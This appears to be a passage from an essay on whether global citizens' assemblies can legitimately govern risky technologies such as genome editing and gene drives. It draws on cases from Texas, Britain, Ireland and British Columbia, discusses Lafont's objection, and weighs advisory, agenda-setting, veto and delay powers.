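The evaluation's lead author had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and her university was a founding partner. These ties make the evaluation's criticisms more convincing and its praise somewhat less so.

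Deliberative polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, provide better evidence of changes in opinion. Researchers question a random sample of people, let them deliberate, and then question them again. Electricity companies in Texas held eight such polls between 1996 and 1998. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent. The companies and regulators took the results seriously, and Texas later became the leading American state for wind power, although its strong winds and open land also helped.

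Such results support the argument in *The ‘Better Argument’ in Legitimate Risk Governance* that deliberation can reduce the influence of distorted perceptions of risk without handing decisions to experts. But the Texans were judging a familiar kind of cost and could change their minds later. People deciding whether to release a self-spreading organism would have much less experience to draw on.

The Global Assembly had far less influence than the Texas polls. Curato and colleagues found little evidence that it affected climate policy. The organizers had not agreed on any formal way for its recommendations to reach the negotiators, and the assembly's question was so broad that the recommendations were too general to settle anything under negotiation. Although Mellier and Wilson both helped to organize the assembly, their *A Global Citizens’ Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023)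 also concludes that its effect on the conference was probably limited.

### Genome editing and the assembly of 2026

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. The twins could pass the changes on to their children. Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020) then proposed a global citizens' assembly on genome editing in *Science*. The assembly would have at least 100 members, none of them scientists, policymakers or activists in the field, according to Science in Public's *Why plumbers and teachers should have a say on designer babies*. Members would meet for a week or more, and might begin by considering whether there should be global principles for regulating the technology.

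National events were to come first. The biotechnology news site GEN reported that organizers in the United States, Britain, Australia and China already had funding for theirs. The Australian jury met at the Museum of Australian Democracy and identified questions for policymakers, but *Genome editing formulating an Australian community response* notes that the jury could not easily answer them in one meeting.

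The British jury met for four days in September 2022 to consider whether the government should ever think about legalizing the editing of embryos to prevent serious genetic conditions, and most members concluded that it should. According to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023), all 21 members were patients or relatives of people with genetic conditions. They understood the stakes better than most people, but they were not a cross-section of the British public.

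The global assembly on genome editing does not appear to have met. *Benefits and limitations of public participation in decisions about science* (2024) concludes that the public has had very little influence on the technical side of the debate. An international summit in 2023 had a session on public engagement, but the session did not contribute to the technical discussion.

The political theorist John Dryzek, lead author of the 2020 proposal, has since changed his emphasis. *Toward a Global Deliberative System for Genome Editing* (Dryzek 2025) argues that random sampling does not guarantee a representative conversation, and suggests recruiting people with a personal stake and deliberately including more people with marginal views. This might have helped the doubters who stayed silent in 2021. But organizers would have to decide which views were marginal, and they could no longer claim that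 the members mirrored humanity.

A second global assembly, on food and climate, met online from January to March 2026. It had 105 members from more than 60 countries, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*. They held 14 three-hour sessions (*Climate and food from a global perspective*) and produced 22 "calls to action". The organizers began looking for local partners in September 2025, about half a year before the assembly ended.

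This assembly had closer ties to a government than its predecessor did, because the organizers worked with Brazil, which held the presidency of the UN climate talks. But the summit in Brazil had ended in November, before the members were chosen, and Brazil could not commit other countries to the assembly's recommendations. Supporters of a Citizens' Track on AI want to make similar deliberation part of international AI governance. So far, neither global assembly has had to decide whether anyone may take an irreversible step.

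### What 100 people can represent

Even a random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.098). If 55 percent of the world's population supports a release, there is still about a 13 percent chance that most members of the sample will oppose it. Balancing the sample by age or education may reduce this error, but recruiting people's friends can add a bias that the formula does not include.

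A random sample will also usually miss small groups, however much they have at stake. In the earlier example of a release that would help a million people and endanger a thousand others, a random sample of 100 would include none of the thousand about 90 percent of the time. A sample of 1,000 would have a margin of error of only 3 points, but it would still include just one of them on average. Under the all-affected principle, the people in most danger should have a say, and a small chance of being selected is a very weak form of one, so they need a separate right to be heard.

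Another difficulty is that deliberation makes members less like the people they represent. If the Texas participants were typical Texans when they arrived, deliberation changed that. The earlier figure of 52 percent showed what Texans thought, and the later figure of 84 percent showed what they might have thought after studying the subject. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out that this informed opinion is hypothetical. Like other forms of hypothetical consent, it can guide a decision but not authorize it.

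### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that an assembly should not make binding decisions, because other citizens would have to defer blindly to strangers. Suppose a woman opposes releasing a technology and an assembly approves it after hearing the evidence. She has no reason to assume that she would have changed her mind in its members' place. She did not choose them, does not know how they reasoned and cannot vote them out.

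Lafont would still let assemblies challenge majority opinion, draw attention to neglected problems and start debates on new ones. The public would then have to make up its own mind. She thinks skipping this step is a false shortcut, because a policy is unlikely to work for long if the people who must live with it have not been persuaded.

Dryzek told GEN that people already trust juries to reach good judgments in court, although defendants do not choose the jurors. But a jury applies laws that a legislature has passed, and a higher court can often correct its verdict. An assembly that approved a gene drive in mosquitoes would also be deciding how much risk was acceptable, and an appeal could not undo the release.

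The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends lotteries in *Open Democracy* (2020) because they give everyone an equal chance to serve, whereas elections favour people who are well known or well connected. Elected legislators, like assembly members, learn things that their voters do not know, but voters can remove them. That is an important advantage for ordinary laws but a smaller one for an irreversible release, which removing legislators would not undo. Voters can still question candidates beforehand and choose between them, which nobody can do with people drawn by lottery.

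Perhaps the best reply to Lafont is that citizens could vote to give an assembly its powers. Someone whose side lost in the assembly would then defer to a procedure she had helped to choose, much as she accepts a court's ruling. This could work within one country, provided citizens could also vote to take the powers away. But no worldwide electorate has authorized an assembly, and the organizers of the 2021 Global Assembly could not authorize it on everyone's behalf.

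The public could also treat an assembly's members as trusted advisers. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggested in 2012 that people who lack time to study an issue could use an assembly's conclusion as a guide. In Oregon, small panels of voters have studied some ballot measures and written a page of findings, which officials send to every household before the vote. This avoids blind deference because voters can read the findings and still vote the other way.

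Dryzek adds in his foreword to the evaluation that people should compare a global assembly with existing alternatives, not an ideal. The UN's public consultations have had little effect, and organizations from rich countries dominate global civil society. This is a good argument for listening to an assembly, but to show that it should have the final say, he would need to explain why people who never agreed to its authority should obey it.

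### Advice, agendas, referendums and vetoes

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) describe a scale of how much power an assembly can have. The scale is meant for AI companies and regulators but applies just as well to other technologies. At the lowest democratic level, the authority decides when to ask for advice and how to use it. Further up, the assembly's decision takes effect unless the authority vetoes it, and above that, the decision is binding. At a still higher level, certain events, such as a plan to release a new model, automatically start a binding process. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues warn that moving up the scale is risky if the members are poorly informed or unrepresentative, because the authority may bind itself to a bad decision.

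Governments can easily ignore a citizens' assembly's advice. In 2020 a French citizens' convention of 150 people made 149 proposals for cutting emissions, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to take forward all but three. Parliament and the government later weakened or dropped many of them, and the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Governments can also stop asking for advice. Swissinfo's *Are citizens’ assemblies on the decline in an era of eroding democracy?* reports that Geneva cancelled an assembly shortly before it was due to start in March 2026, and that Germany's federal government abolished its citizen participation unit in 2025.

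An advisory assembly can alert officials to a problem they have not noticed, and it needs little authority of its own because someone else makes the decision. But a developer could cite the assembly's favourable advice as if it were consent.

In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens sets the agenda for citizens' assemblies, and parliament has to discuss the assemblies' recommendations and explain any refusal. South Korea's national climate assembly is also permanent. Its legal basis dates from March 2026 and it began work in May, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026). It can only propose policies, but abolishing it would be harder than declining to hold another assembly.

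A global assembly with the power to set an agenda could require governments to consider a gene drive before anyone applied to release one. This would help with Collingridge's dilemma, since governments often leave a technology alone until it has become hard to control. It would also address Jasanoff's question about framing if the members could choose their own subjects, whereas in 2021 the expert committee chose the question for them.

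The Canadian province of British Columbia promised to hold a referendum on whatever voting system a citizens' assembly of 160 people recommended. In 2005 almost 58 percent of voters supported the assembly's recommendation, but it failed because the government had set a threshold of 60 percent. When the province asked voters again in 2009, only 39 percent were in favour.

Ireland's experience was also mixed. In 2017, 64 percent of an assembly's members voted to allow abortion for any reason, and the following year 66 percent of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. But in 2024 voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that had grown out of another assembly's work, although the government had changed the wording. An assembly's conclusion is therefore not a reliable substitute for a public vote.

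Referendums answer Lafont's objection because everyone gets to decide. A worldwide referendum would be difficult to hold, since no institution could organize it and some governments do not hold free elections. A global assembly could instead trigger votes in national legislatures, which would give the decision to legislators, who already have some authority.

Giving a global citizens' assembly a veto is easier to justify than giving it the power to approve a release, because a later assembly can reverse a refusal but not a release. Sampling error alone could lead an assembly to approve or refuse wrongly. Suppose 45 percent of people would support a release if they had studied it. A randomly drawn assembly of 100 would approve it by a majority about 13 percent of the time. If two separately drawn assemblies both had to approve, the chance would fall to about 2 percent.

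Requiring two assemblies to approve a release would add protection, but it would also block some releases that most people wanted. If 55 percent of people would support a release, one assembly would approve it about 82 percent of the time, but two would both approve it only about 67 percent of the time. Two assemblies would provide much less protection if they heard from the same experts.

A permanent veto would let 100 unelected people stop a malaria programme indefinitely. A power to delay a release for a year, while legislatures in the affected countries reconsidered it, would do less harm if the assembly were wrong. Lafont could accept a delay more easily than a veto, because it would give other people time to decide. The delay would bind only countries that had agreed to it by treaty, so a government determined to go ahead could refuse to sign.
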